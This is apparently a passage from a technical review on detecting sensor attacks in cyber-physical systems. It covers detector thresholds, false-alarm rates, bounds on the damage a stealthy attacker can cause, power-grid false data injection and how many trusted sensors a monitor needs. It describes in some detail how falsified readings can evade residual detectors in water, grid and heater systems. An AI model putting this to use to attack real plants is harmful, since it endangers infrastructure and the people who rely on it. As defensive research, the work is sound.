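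Underestimating the standard deviation even slightly can greatly increase false alarms. If the standard deviation in the two-sensor example is 14% larger than the engineer assumed, the average of z is 2.6 instead of 2. The chi-squared detector then produces about 23 false alarms a day instead of one. The CUSUM detector produces one roughly every half minute, because 2.6 exceeds the bias of 2.5 and the total climbs even when nothing is wrong. A small bias helps CUSUM detect slight deviations, but it also makes the detector sensitive to small errors in the model.

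Noise can also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, simulated a two-sensor system with a chi-squared detector tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate. When they drew the noise from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the false-alarm rate was 29.81%. The heavy tails probably explain only a small part of the increase, because if z came directly from a two-dimensional version of that distribution with the correct covariance, about 6% of readings would exceed the threshold. The simulated noise may have had a larger spread than the detector assumed.

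Tail shape matters much more at strict thresholds. For the same distribution with the correct covariance, about 0.3% of readings exceed the threshold of 27.3, so the monitor that should produce one false alarm a day would produce about 2,700. An engineer who tested the detector only at a 5% false-alarm rate would have found almost nothing wrong.

Renganathan and colleagues propose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below A for any noise distribution with the right mean and covariance:

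α = p/A

For two sensors and a 5% false alarm rate, the formula gives a threshold of 40, compared with 5.99 for Gaussian noise. In their simulation, the higher threshold cut false alarms under heavy-tailed noise to 0.83%, though they warn that it also lets an undetected attacker do more damage. For one false alarm a day in the example above, the formula gives a threshold of 1,728,000. If the residuals are uncorrelated, one residual alone would have to reach about 1,300 times its normal spread to trigger an alarm. For a level gauge with a spread of 3 mm, that is an error of 3.9 m, which is more than three times the 1.1 m level at which the tank overflows.

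Several methods take a middle course. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (Hashemi and Ruths, 2019) approximates the real noise by a mixture of Gaussians and calculates the threshold from that mixture. *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses more information about the distribution's shape than the mean and covariance. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) gives a threshold formula for a different test and reports performance comparable to an optimal CUSUM test. The formula needs only an upper limit on the noise's spread, but the noise must still have tails about as light as a Gaussian's. *OT-DETECT* (Das and Ganguly, 2026) adapts CUSUM to residual distributions known only from samples, but it needs samples recorded under attack as well as in normal operation,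 and few plants have attack samples.

### Setting the threshold from recorded data

An engineer can set the threshold without making assumptions about the noise by recording the detector's output during normal operation and choosing the value that 95% of the outputs stay below, or a different percentage if the required false-alarm rate calls for it. The recording must be free of faults and attacks, or the threshold will be set to tolerate them.

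Umsonst and colleagues calculated that, for a 5% target, 2,180 independent samples are enough for 95% confidence that the true rate lies between 4% and 6%, whatever the distribution. Consecutive CUSUM values are not independent, because each total builds on the last. When the researchers used 2,180 consecutive values, 34.1% of the resulting thresholds gave rates outside that range. With the same number of values drawn at random from a longer recording, fewer than 5% did in an experiment with two heaters held at 40 °C for about four hours.

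Rare false alarms take far longer to measure. At one false alarm a day, a hundred days of data would contain only about a hundred, enough to determine the rate to within about 20%. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) reports that, in simulations of 1,000 random systems, designers could often lower the threshold to 75% of the value that rules out false alarms without causing significantly more of them. But each simulation covered only 100 seconds, too short to show whether a particular system would have one false alarm a day or ten.

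Recorded data can also show which assumption has failed.

| Sign in normal data | Likely cause | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average z well above the number of sensors | Spread set too low, or a poor model | Too many false alarms, especially with CUSUM |
| Average z well below the number of sensors | Spread set too high | Larger deviations pass without an alarm |
| Average z correct, but too many extreme values | Heavy-tailed noise | Many more false alarms than planned at strict thresholds |
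| Average residual not zero | Miscalibrated sensor or biased model | More sensitive to deviations in one direction than in the other |
| Each residual resembles the one before | Model omits a slow process | False alarms in runs, and wrong thresholds for windowed and CUSUM detectors |
| False alarms concentrated at certain times | Operating point moves | Overall rate hides large differences |

The last problem, changing conditions, is easy to miss because the overall false-alarm rate can still be right. Suppose the residuals of two uncorrelated sensors have a spread of 2 mm at night and 4 mm during the day, when people draw water. A single threshold tuned to a 1% false-alarm rate over the full 24 hours gives 2% by day and almost no false alarms at night. An attacker could then push one residual to 11 mm at night without an alarm, whereas a threshold set from night data would trigger an alarm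 at 6 mm. The heater experiment avoided this problem by holding the temperature constant and discarding the first 13 minutes of warm-up, and Umsonst and colleagues leave changing conditions to future work.

Separate thresholds for day and night solve this, but an attacker might also change the signal that switches between them. A protected clock is a safer signal than the flow meter, because a false flow reading could select the looser threshold at night.

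## Estimating the damage an undetected attacker could do

The threshold that limits false alarms also determines how much an attacker can do without triggering an alarm. The usual plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate does not show how much that is, because engineers run the same attacks at every threshold, whereas an attacker who knows the threshold adapts to it.

Urbina and colleagues measure damage as the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause in a chosen quantity, such as the water level. They plot this against the expected time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less deviation.

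The designer finds the time between false alarms by running the detector on a recording of normal operation and dividing the recording's length by the number of alarms. The designer then uses a model of the plant to calculate the largest deviation an attack can cause without raising an alarm. Data from a working plant are best for counting false alarms, but simulation is best for estimating damage because a test attack could wreck a real plant. A testbed can supply both figures, though its false alarms are less representative and safety still rules out some attacks.

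### Three meanings of "undetected"

The estimated damage depends on what the attacker must do to count as undetected. Researchers often use "stealthy" for two different cases, which Hashemi and colleagues separate.

A zero-alarm attack keeps the detector's statistic at or below its threshold. This limits how far the attacker can falsify each reading, but it also suppresses the false alarms that noise would normally cause. If a detector usually gives a false alarm every few seconds, an operator may notice the silence. If false alarms average one a day, silence is weak evidence of an attack, since there is a 5% chance of three days without one in normal operation.

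A hidden attack triggers alarms at the usual false-alarm rate. A chi-squared detector records only that a reading crossed the threshold, not by how much, so the attacker can exceed it by any amount when an alarm is triggered. In theory the damage has no limit, even in a stable plant. In a simulated two-sensor system with a 5% false-alarm rate, the attacker had to reach ten or a hundred times the threshold before the effect on the plant grew noticeably.

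A second, higher threshold can easily catch excursions of that size. For the two-sensor monitor that takes ten readings a second, normal Gaussian noise exceeds a chi-squared value of 40 about once in 18 months. A second threshold at 40 would therefore add almost no false alarms, and it would cap what a hidden attacker gains. Setting the main threshold to give only one false alarm a day also helps, because it limits a hidden attacker to one excursion a day.

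Both definitions refer to one particular detector. A more demanding definition asks whether any statistical test could tell the attacked residuals from normal ones. Researchers usually measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions q₁ and q₂:

D(q₁‖q₂) = ∫ q₁(x) log(q₁(x)/q₂(x)) dx

The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, in which case no test on the residuals can do better than guessing. Anand and colleagues describe detectors that use the divergence to compare recent residuals with recorded normal ones. They also describe methods that bound the probability that the system leaves a safe set when the attacker must keep the divergence small.

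For a constant shift of s standard deviations in one Gaussian residual, the divergence is s²/2 per reading. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.005 and raises the average chi-squared value from 2 to 2.01, a change that a CUSUM detector with a bias of 2.5 would not detect. But the evidence accumulates over a day's 864,000 readings, and the average residual for the day would be 93 of its own standard deviations from zero. A daily check of the average would reveal the shift, although a slightly miscalibrated gauge would look the same.

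False readings can have exactly the right statistics and still do harm. If they contain no information about the plant, the residuals look normal while the estimate stops following the real state. In the tank, the level residual has a spread of 3 mm and the filter corrects its estimate by a third of the residual each cycle, so the estimate is normally off by about 1.4 mm. After an hour of these false readings, the typical error would be about 27 mm, even if the attacker made no attempt to steer it. The tank's design allows only 10 mm for errors in the estimate.

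### How far the state can go

The reachable set contains every state an undetected attacker could drive the plant into. If none of those states is unsafe, the design withstands that attacker. Computing the set exactly is usually intractable, so researchers enclose it in an ellipsoid and check that the ellipsoid stays clear of the unsafe region. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the reachable set may be smaller than the ellipsoid.

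Hashemi and colleagues compare two ways of finding the ellipsoid. One solves an optimisation problem, which gives a looser bound but lets engineers adjust the filter and controller together to shrink the ellipsoid. The other adds up the possible effects of each cycle geometrically and gives a tighter bound. In their simulations of zero-alarm attacks, both bounds came close to the set of states the plant reached.

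Some studies measure damage by the ellipsoid's volume, and others by its distance from the region to be avoided or protected. Distance is more useful for a safety constraint, because a large ellipsoid may extend only in harmless directions and so be less dangerous than a small one that crosses the limit.

Whether the reachable set has a limit at all depends on how the plant behaves without correction. In normal operation the filter keeps its error small because part of the error shows up in each residual. An attacker who controls all the readings removes that information. For a plant with a single state, the error then follows

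next error = f × present error + d

where d is the push that the detector allows per cycle and f describes what the plant does to a deviation when nothing corrects it. The table shows the error if the push is always as large as the detector allows.

| f | Example | Error after 50 cycles | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A warm object cooling to room temperature | 9.9 d | Levels off at 10 d |
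| 1 | A water tank | 50 d | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | A pendulum balanced upright | 1,164 d | Grows exponentially |

A plant is open-loop unstable if deviations grow by themselves, as in the last row. The controller acts on the estimate, so a growing estimation error causes a growing deviation in the plant. Hashemi and colleagues therefore restrict their bounds to stable plants. Anand and colleagues add that even an attack that does not grow can cause unlimited damage. The damage is unlimited in the linear model, whereas a real pendulum falls over. A stricter threshold delays this failure but does not prevent it.

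An attacker who controls only some of the sensors may not be able to do this much damage undetected, because a sensor outside the attacker's control will reveal the growing deviation if it registers it. Mo and Sinopoli's condition for destabilising a plant undetected covers such attackers, and their paper also gives a way to make the plant more resilient. They have since announced that their proof of one theorem was wrong, but they say the theorem holds and have posted a sketch of a new proof.

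The water tank is a borderline case, since a change in its water level neither fades nor grows by itself. Suppose the detector tests a single level gauge and averages one false alarm a day. With one reading every ten seconds, its chi-squared threshold is 14.9, which allows residuals of up to 11.6 mm. The filter corrects its estimate by a third of the residual, so an undetected attacker can shift the estimate by up to 3.9 mm per cycle.

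The tank's trigger level leaves a margin of one centimetre, which is meant for ordinary estimation errors and gives almost no protection against a falsified gauge. The attacker would use it up in three cycles, or half a minute, and could build up a gap of 30 cm in 13 minutes. Tightening the detector to a 1% false-alarm rate would hardly help, because the margin would still last only 40 seconds.

### What a stricter threshold achieves in a stable plant

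For stable plants, Tunga and colleagues give a formula for the largest lasting deviation that a zero-alarm attack can cause on average:

largest deviation = m √α

Here α is the chi-squared threshold and m is the largest factor by which the following matrix can stretch a vector:

M = (I − F − GK)⁻¹ GK (I − F)⁻¹ L Σ^(1/2)

F describes the plant's own behaviour, G the effect of commands, K the controller's response to the estimate, L the filter's response to residuals, and Σ the normal covariance of the residuals. The factor (I − F)⁻¹ is the matrix version of 1/(1 − f), which gave the limit of 10 d in the table above.

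The same m applies to the other detectors, so a designer can compare detectors without knowing m. For CUSUM, the bias b replaces α. For a detector that sums ℓ readings and has a threshold β, the average allowance β/ℓ replaces α. (The published formula divides √β by ℓ instead of √ℓ. That would make the bound shrink to zero as the window grows, which contradicts the limit that Tunga and colleagues derive.) Here is the comparison for the monitor with two sensors and ten readings a second:

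| Detector | Lasting allowance per reading | Bound, as a share of the second row |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 1% false alarms | 9.21 | 58% |
| Chi-squared, one false alarm a day | 27.3 | 100% |
| Windowed, 50 readings | about 3.6 | 37% |
| CUSUM, bias 2.5 | 2.5 | 30% |
| CUSUM, bias just above 2 | about 2 | 27% |

Raising the chi-squared threshold from 9.21 to 27.3 makes the bound about 1.7 times as large. Switching to a CUSUM detector with a bias near 2 then reduces the bound to about 27% of that larger value. The CUSUM threshold τ does not appear in the formula, so the designer can raise τ to limit false alarms without changing the lasting damage.

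However, a high τ allows more damage in the short run. With a bias of 2.5 and a threshold of 57, the CUSUM detector allows a single residual of up to 7.7 standard deviations without an alarm if its running total starts at zero. The limit is 5.2 for the chi-squared detector, and 13.5 for the windowed detector if the rest of its window is empty. A short peak is enough to break a safety constraint, so a designer needs to calculate the peak deviation as well as the lasting one. Running a chi-squared and a CUSUM detector side by side limits both. With the chi-squared threshold of 28.7 from the earlier example, any single residual above 5.4 standard deviations raises an alarm.

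The matrix M also shows which combination of sensors is most dangerous to falsify. Tunga and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor with three sensors, where the worst combination caused 163% more damage than an attack that treated all three alike. The designer can use that combination to decide which sensor to protect first.

### Tests on real water systems

Urbina and colleagues applied their measure to the acid-dosing stage and the tank of their testbed. For the acid-dosing stage, they compared three models of how the pH responds to the pump, each combined with a detector that keeps a history. An undetected attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the pH below 5 against a linear model with 20 state variables or a nonlinear model of order 50, and more than five minutes against a nonlinear model of order 100.

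The result for the order-50 model seems to depend on the threshold, because in a separate four-minute trial both nonlinear models kept the pH above 5. No model prevented the damage indefinitely. The plotted comparison covers only settings with about two minutes or less between false alarms, which no operator would accept for long. At a usable threshold, with fewer false alarms, the attacker would probably need less time to do the damage.

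The researchers compared detectors on the tank because it has a simple and accurate model. They ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With a memoryless test, the attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. A CUSUM test prevented any spill at a setting that averaged 170 minutes between false alarms.

That figure is uncertain. The researchers counted false alarms during eight hours of normal operation, so an average of 170 minutes corresponds to about three alarms. With so few, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one to thirteen hours. The setting may also suit one tank better than a whole plant, because a hundred detectors that each gave a false alarm every 170 minutes would together produce about 850 a day.

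The researchers also recorded network traffic at a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers. They could not attack the facility, but they calculated what undetected ten-minute attacks on the recorded signals could achieve. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than a memoryless test. Most detection schemes in their literature survey were nevertheless memoryless.

The facility's data contained 4,310 pairs of significantly correlated signals. Models that used such a correlation reduced the possible deviation further, assuming the attacker falsified only one signal of the pair. A plant may therefore be able to tighten its bound with sensors it already has.

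### Does the assumed attacker know too much?

Few real attackers are likely to have the full knowledge and access these bounds assume, so the bounds may exaggerate the danger. Hashemi and colleagues compare the assumption to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake, because if the damage from a strong attacker is acceptable, so is the damage from a weaker one. This justifies using the bound as a ceiling, but it doesn't show how close a real attack could come to it.

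*Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2021) tested this on two small heaters that a controller held at 40 °C. The attacker had an exact copy of the operator's model and could read and alter both temperature signals, but could not see the current internal values of the controller or the detector and had to work them out before launching the main attack.

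When the controller had no integral action, the attacker could easily work out its internal state almost exactly after five minutes of reading the sensor data. Working out the state of a detector that keeps a history took another two minutes. The main attack then lasted up to half an hour.

| Controller | Detector | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Alarms during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
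| Without integral action | Chi-squared | 16.8 °C | About 18 °C | No |
| Without integral action | History-keeping | 4.79 °C | 3.64 °C | No |
| With integral action | History-keeping | 9.13 °C | 14.06 °C | Yes |

The first two rows show that the calculated bounds were realistic, since the measured rises differed from them by little more than 1 °C. They also confirm that keeping a history helps, since it cut the measured rise to about a fifth. The history-keeping detector used an exponentially weighted average, which is related to CUSUM but gives residuals less weight as they age.

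Many practical controllers have integral action, which adds up past errors so that the controller can correct a persistent one. Integral action made the controller's state much harder to infer. After half an hour the attacker's estimate still had not converged, and the remaining error caused alarms before the main attack began. But the controller also added up the false readings, so the heater became hotter. If an attacker learned the controller's state some other way, integral action would make an undetected attack worse.

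Umsonst and Sandberg had similar success when they added random noise to the state of the controller that had no integral action. The attacker could no longer infer the state, and the detector raised an alarm almost as soon as the main attack began. The heater still warmed by about 18 °C, because nothing in the experiment acted on the alarm.

The experiments answer part of the objection. Lack of access to the controller's internal state may protect a system for only a few minutes. But the researchers gave the attacker an exact model, so the experiments do not show what happens when the model is poor. The researchers argue that a determined attacker will eventually obtain a model. An attacker may also be able to learn a substitute from recorded data. A designer who relies on keeping the model secret would have to show that neither is feasible.

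In other respects the tests were too favourable to the defender. The thresholds were set for a false alarm every 20 seconds. Reducing that to one a day would require raising the chi-squared threshold from 5.99 to 22.7. The predicted temperature rise would then increase from 16.8 °C to about 33 °C, if the linear model still held that far from 40 °C.

An attacker also need not stay undetected throughout the attack. Anand and colleagues mention models in which the attacker accepts some risk of detection. If a tank is already a few centimetres from overflowing, an alarm is useful only if the inlet can still close in time. The designer's estimate should therefore include both the undetected damage and any damage the attacker could do between the alarm and the response.

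### Predicting the damage while the plant runs

A bound calculated during design may not fit a plant whose operating conditions keep changing. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2023) proposes repeating the safety check continually during operation. The monitor checks whether an attacker could drive the plant into an unsafe state within a given time without being detected.

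Most of the work takes place in advance. Engineers calculate an ellipsoid that contains the errors an undetected attacker could have introduced into the state estimate. During operation, the monitor predicts how the estimate will develop, centres the ellipsoid on each predicted value and checks whether it touches the unsafe region. If a state x is unsafe when cᵀx reaches b, the remaining margin is

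margin = b − cᵀx̂ − √(cᵀQc)

where x̂ is the predicted estimate and Q is the matrix that describes the ellipsoid's shape. The published distance formula has the state in place of c under the root, apparently a misprint. A margin of zero or less triggers a warning, and the time until the first such prediction tells operators how long they have to react.

For the tank, the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose an undetected attacker could have lowered the estimate by up to 8 cm since someone last checked the level by hand. If the estimate is 0.95 m, the water may be as high as 1.03 m. At full inflow, the tank could then overflow in 14 seconds instead of the 30 seconds calculated from the estimate.

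Azzam and colleagues tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. In one scenario, false level readings caused the reactor to overflow, and the ordinary detector raised an alarm only around when it overflowed. In two others, the detector raised no alarm until the damage occurred. A conventional monitor, which measured the distance between the plant's estimated state and the danger zone, showed the plant moving away from danger in all three scenarios, while the new monitor warned that damage was possible.

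Predictions that looked only a short time ahead missed many dangerous attacks, while those that looked 45 minutes or more ahead caused many unnecessary warnings. Looking 15 minutes ahead gave a true-positive rate of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 4.05%. Even a prediction of about 30 minutes took less than the 1.8 seconds between readings to calculate, so the method is fast enough for continuous use.

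Every simulation used to calculate the false-positive rate contained an attack. A false positive was a case in which the monitor gave a warning but the ordinary detector caught the attacker before any damage. The rate therefore does not show how often the monitor would give warnings in a plant that nobody was attacking. Such warnings could be frequent, since the monitor estimates what an attacker could do without detecting whether one is present. Azzam and colleagues concede that the monitor may be overly conservative in normal operation. Before connecting such a monitor to an automatic shutdown, an engineer would need to run it on a long recording of normal operation and count the warnings.

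## Checking whether the readings can show that the system is safe

A lower alarm threshold restricts an attacker who must keep the residuals small, but some systems allow false readings that don't change the residuals at all, and lowering the threshold has no effect on those. The designer therefore needs to check whether a safe state and an unsafe state could ever produce the same readings, because no detector could then tell the two states apart.

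### False readings that agree with one another

The best-known example comes from power grids. Operators estimate a grid's state from its meters, often with the simplified model

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state, e is the meter error, and H is a matrix that depends on the grid's layout and lines. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, and the standard check raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check misses any falsification of the form Hc, where c is an arbitrary error in the state. Adding Hc to the readings moves the best-fitting state from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

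(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

For example, suppose 60 megawatts flow into a junction and leave on two lines, 40 on one and 20 on the other, with a meter on each of the three. If an attacker changes only the 40 reading to 50, the outgoing readings add up to 10 megawatts more than the incoming one. If the attacker also changes the 60 reading to 70, the readings add up, and the operator wrongly believes that the 40-megawatt line carries 50.

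For a grid with m meters and n state variables, such a falsification always exists if the attacker can alter more than m − n meters. The defender must therefore secure at least n meters. The junction has three meters and two independent flows, so it needs two secure meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying ten was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one state variable. Grid engineers already had methods for handling several related bad measurements at once, but they all began with the same residual test.

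Liu and colleagues concluded that the attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids. The attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong. The point about guarded meters is weaker today for grids that also rely on data from customers' solar inverters.

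The standard grid check also treats each set of readings separately. A monitor that uses the system's dynamics is harder to deceive because it can compare readings over time. But in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) showed that even such a monitor cannot detect an attack if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation. In a model of a city's water network, they found that an attacker could hide the theft of water from a reservoir in this way.

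The tank with a single level gauge has the same weakness. If the gauge has read 25 cm too low since before the monitor's records began, every reading matches a tank with 25 cm less water. Flow meters do not help, because both tanks would gain and lose the same amounts. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) give the general rule for linear systems in *Sparsity in control problems*. Constant sensor offsets cannot be separated from the state if the state matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, which means that some deviation, like a change in the tank's level, neither fades nor grows by itself.

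Adding sensors does not solve the problem if an attacker might falsify all of them, because each new reading brings a new unknown error. The designer has to assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker can falsify.

### How many gauges can outvote a false one

The simplest case is one tank with several identical gauges. Suppose the water is at 1.05 m, above the trigger level of 1.00 m, and each false gauge reads 0.80 m.

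| Gauges | False gauges | Readings at 0.80 m | Readings at 1.05 m | Can the monitor determine the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes, if at most one gauge is false |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes, if at most two gauges are false |

In general, 2q + 1 gauges are needed to tolerate q false ones. Three gauges therefore tolerate one false gauge, and a fourth does not raise that number, although it is useful if one breaks. Two gauges are enough to detect that one is false, but not to identify which one or find the true level.

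Real gauges also disagree slightly because of noise, so a monitor would use the median instead of looking for exact matches. With five readings, of which at most two are false, the median always lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings, however extreme the false ones are.

The attack budget is therefore one for three gauges and two for five. Counting gauges is misleading, however, if they share a weakness. For example, if five gauges send their signals over one network, an intruder on that network can change all five, which exceeds the budget of two. The designer should use the input table to check that the channels are separate before relying on the budget.

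### Sensors that measure different things

Most systems have sensors for different quantities, and the system's dynamics relate their readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out when such readings determine the state. It considers a linear system, in which multiplying the state by a matrix A gives the next state and multiplying it by a matrix C gives the sensor readings. If two possible states differ by z, their readings differ by Cz now, CAz one step later, CA²z the step after that, and so on.

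Their theorem concerns T rounds of readings in which up to q sensors are false. The false readings can be wrong by any amount, but the same sensors must be false throughout. The monitor can recover the state if and only if, for every nonzero z,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

The left side is the number of sensors that respond to the difference at least once. For identical gauges on one tank, every gauge responds to any difference in the level, so the condition again requires at least 2q + 1 gauges.

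A sensor can help determine a quantity it does not measure if the system's dynamics link that quantity to one it does. Suppose an upper tank drains into a lower tank with the same base area, 5% of the upper tank's water flows down each cycle, and all other flows are known. If the upper level is 10 cm higher than expected, the lower level will be 5 mm higher than expected one cycle later, and the lower tank's difference will keep growing. Three gauges on the lower tank can therefore determine both levels even if one of them gives false readings. Three gauges on the upper tank would not determine the lower level, because no water flows back up.

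A system is s-sparse observable if the state can still be worked out after any s sensors are removed, a definition that Ballotta and colleagues credit to Shoukry and Tabuada. The theorem is equivalent to saying that tolerating q false sensors requires 2q-sparse observability. The three gauges on the lower tank meet this condition for q = 1, because any one of them, if accurate, is enough to work out the state.

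No system can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems with p sensors can tolerate the maximum number of false sensors within this limit, which is p/2 − 1, rounded up. They also proved that using more rounds of readings than the system has state variables does not increase the number it can tolerate.

Finding the true state is harder than knowing that the readings determine it. The most reliable method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the data, but the number of possible sets grows too fast for this to be practical in large systems. Fawzi and colleagues propose a much quicker method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of false sensors. It sometimes tolerates fewer false sensors, so a designer who uses it should calculate how many it can tolerate.

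### What a runtime monitor needs

Al-Eryani connected this theory to runtime assurance for monitors that switch to the fallback only once the state has left the trigger set. Under certain assumptions, such a monitor can keep the system safe against an attacker who controls any q channels, whatever the learned controller does, if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

If the condition fails, no monitor that uses the same channels can make up for the missing information, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power. A monitor could still keep the system safe by sometimes interrupting safe operation, but this would make the system less available.

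The requirement is 2q instead of q because the attacker only has to hide part of the difference between two states. In Al-Eryani's mobile phone network, six cells form a ring, and load shed by one cell moves to its neighbours. Each cell has one channel based on handset reports, and two cells also have a base-station counter. Suppose the cells are numbered around the ring and the counters are in cells 3 and 6. The readings in the middle column then have two possible explanations.

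| Cell | True load if the readings for 1 and 2 are false | Reading | True load if the readings for 4 and 5 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too high | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | Too high | Normal | Normal |
| 3 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 4 | Low | Low | Normal |
| 5 | Low | Low | Normal |
| 6 | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The first explanation is unsafe and the second is safe, and each involves two false channels. The counters do not help tell them apart because cells 3 and 6 each lie between an overloaded neighbour and an equally underloaded one, so the effects on them cancel out. The two explanations differ in four channels, but the attacker only needs to falsify two of these and can leave the other two unchanged. The network can therefore tolerate one false channel but not two, so its budget is one.

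Pasqualetti and colleagues found the same doubling for a wider class of attacks, which can alter the physical system as well as the readings. An attack on k components can be impossible to identify if and only if some set of at most 2k components allows an undetectable attack.

Checking every combination of channels soon becomes impossible as a network grows. Al-Eryani instead examines the natural patterns in which load spreads through the network and counts the channels that respond to each. For a network of 500 cells and 503 channels, this took about three minutes and gave a budget of 125. Testing every combination would have taken about 10¹⁴⁹ checks. The method saves little or no computation for some layouts, such as a chain in which load spreads in only one direction.

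### When the monitor needs only part of the state

A monitor has to determine whether the system is about to break its safety constraint. This does not always require the whole state, and some errors in the state estimate do not affect the result.

In the example with two tanks, suppose one gauge is on the upper tank and two are on the lower. If the two lower gauges disagree, the monitor cannot determine which is right, so the budget for determining both levels is zero. But any difference in the upper level eventually affects all three gauges, so if only the upper tank can overflow dangerously, the budget is one.

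Al-Eryani's second theorem states this precisely for a safety constraint on an output Hx, where H selects or combines the parts of the state that matter for safety. (This H is unrelated to the matrix in the power-grid model.) The monitor can tolerate q false channels if and only if every difference in the state that changes Hx still affects some reading after any 2q channels are removed. Differences that do not change Hx need not affect any reading.

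In the ring network, the budget depends on which constraint the operator chooses.

| Safety constraint | Attack budget |
|---|---|
| No cell may be overloaded | 1 |
| One particular cell may not be overloaded | 2 |
| Two particular cells on opposite sides may not be overloaded | 2 |
| Three neighbouring cells may not be overloaded | 1 |
| Three alternating cells may not be overloaded | 1 |
| The total load may not be too high | 3 |

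These results follow from the hidden pattern, which moves load between cells without changing the total and so cannot conceal a breach of a limit on total load. Any change in the total eventually affects all eight channels, which is more than twice three. The higher budget for a single cell depends on that cell having a counter. A constraint on cell 1 alone would still have a budget of one, because the hidden pattern overloads that cell.

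The effect extends beyond one small ring. Al-Eryani tested 32 networks of three types, and a constraint on total load increased the budget in 78% of them, with a median gain of four channels. A constraint on a single cell increased it in 56%, with a median gain of one channel. Neither constraint increased the budget in any network with a chain layout.

A higher budget is worthwhile only if the narrower constraint covers every serious danger. Limiting the total load does not protect customers in an overloaded cell, because an empty cell elsewhere can keep the total under the limit. The designer should first decide what must not happen, and then calculate the budget.

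### Trusted channels and where to put them

The budgets so far assume that any channel could be false. Someone who controls handsets in the phone network can falsify the handset channels but not the counters inside the base station. Al-Eryani calculated how much this restriction helps.

| Trusted counters | Budget if any channel may be false | Budget if only handset channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
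| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the budget rises from two to six, which is every handset channel in the network, because the three counters determine the state by themselves and the monitor can ignore the handset reports. With two counters on opposite sides, the monitor still needs those reports to find the hidden pattern. For the same reason, a monitor that reads only messages an attacker could influence has a budget of zero.

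For the tank, tolerating one false gauge takes three ordinary gauges, but a single trusted channel, meaning a gauge that nobody can falsify, would be enough. The guarantee then depends entirely on that gauge, so the designer must be sure that it is accurate and beyond an attacker's reach.

The position of trusted sensors matters as well as their number. Two counters in neighbouring cells gave the ring a budget of two, even if the counters themselves might be false, while two counters as far apart as possible gave a budget of one. The hidden pattern leaves opposite cells unchanged, so two counters there can both miss it. No hidden pattern leaves two neighbouring cells unchanged, so two neighbouring counters, if they can be trusted, determine the whole state of this ring even if all six handset channels are false.

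Al-Eryani warns against turning this into a rule, since spreading the counters out could work better in a different network. The designer should list the patterns that the counters could miss, then place the counters so that every pattern affects at least one. Finding the smallest set of positions that does this is hard for large networks. A simple method that repeatedly adds the counter covering the most remaining patterns found the best solution in all five cases that Al-Eryani tested.

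Changing how the system behaves can also increase the budget. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant whose local controller has secure access to the state, while a remote supervisor receives readings over an insecure network. If the local controller can steer every part of the state, engineers can tune it to make the supervisor's budget as high as the number of sensors allows, and still choose almost freely how quickly the plant settles after a disturbance.

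### Assumptions that can change the answer

Al-Eryani's theorems assume a linear model, no measurement noise and a monitor that reacts without delay. The real network is nonlinear, and its load arrives in random bursts. Al-Eryani therefore claims only that the same mechanisms would operate in real networks, not that the budgets would be the same.

The theorems' condition is still necessary when the readings are noisy, because noise does not make two states distinguishable if they can produce identical readings. But the condition is no longer sufficient, because a difference between states may change the readings too little to stand out from the noise. In the example with two tanks, a 10 cm difference in the upper level changes the lower level by only 5 mm in the first cycle, which a gauge with a spread of 3 mm could easily miss.

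The designer therefore needs to know how strongly the readings respond. Al-Eryani defines a margin γ, which is the weakest response of the remaining readings to a unit change in the safety output after the worst 2q channels are removed. If the total noise in the readings is at most v, a monitor that allows for every possible state can avoid unnecessary interruptions if and only if

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

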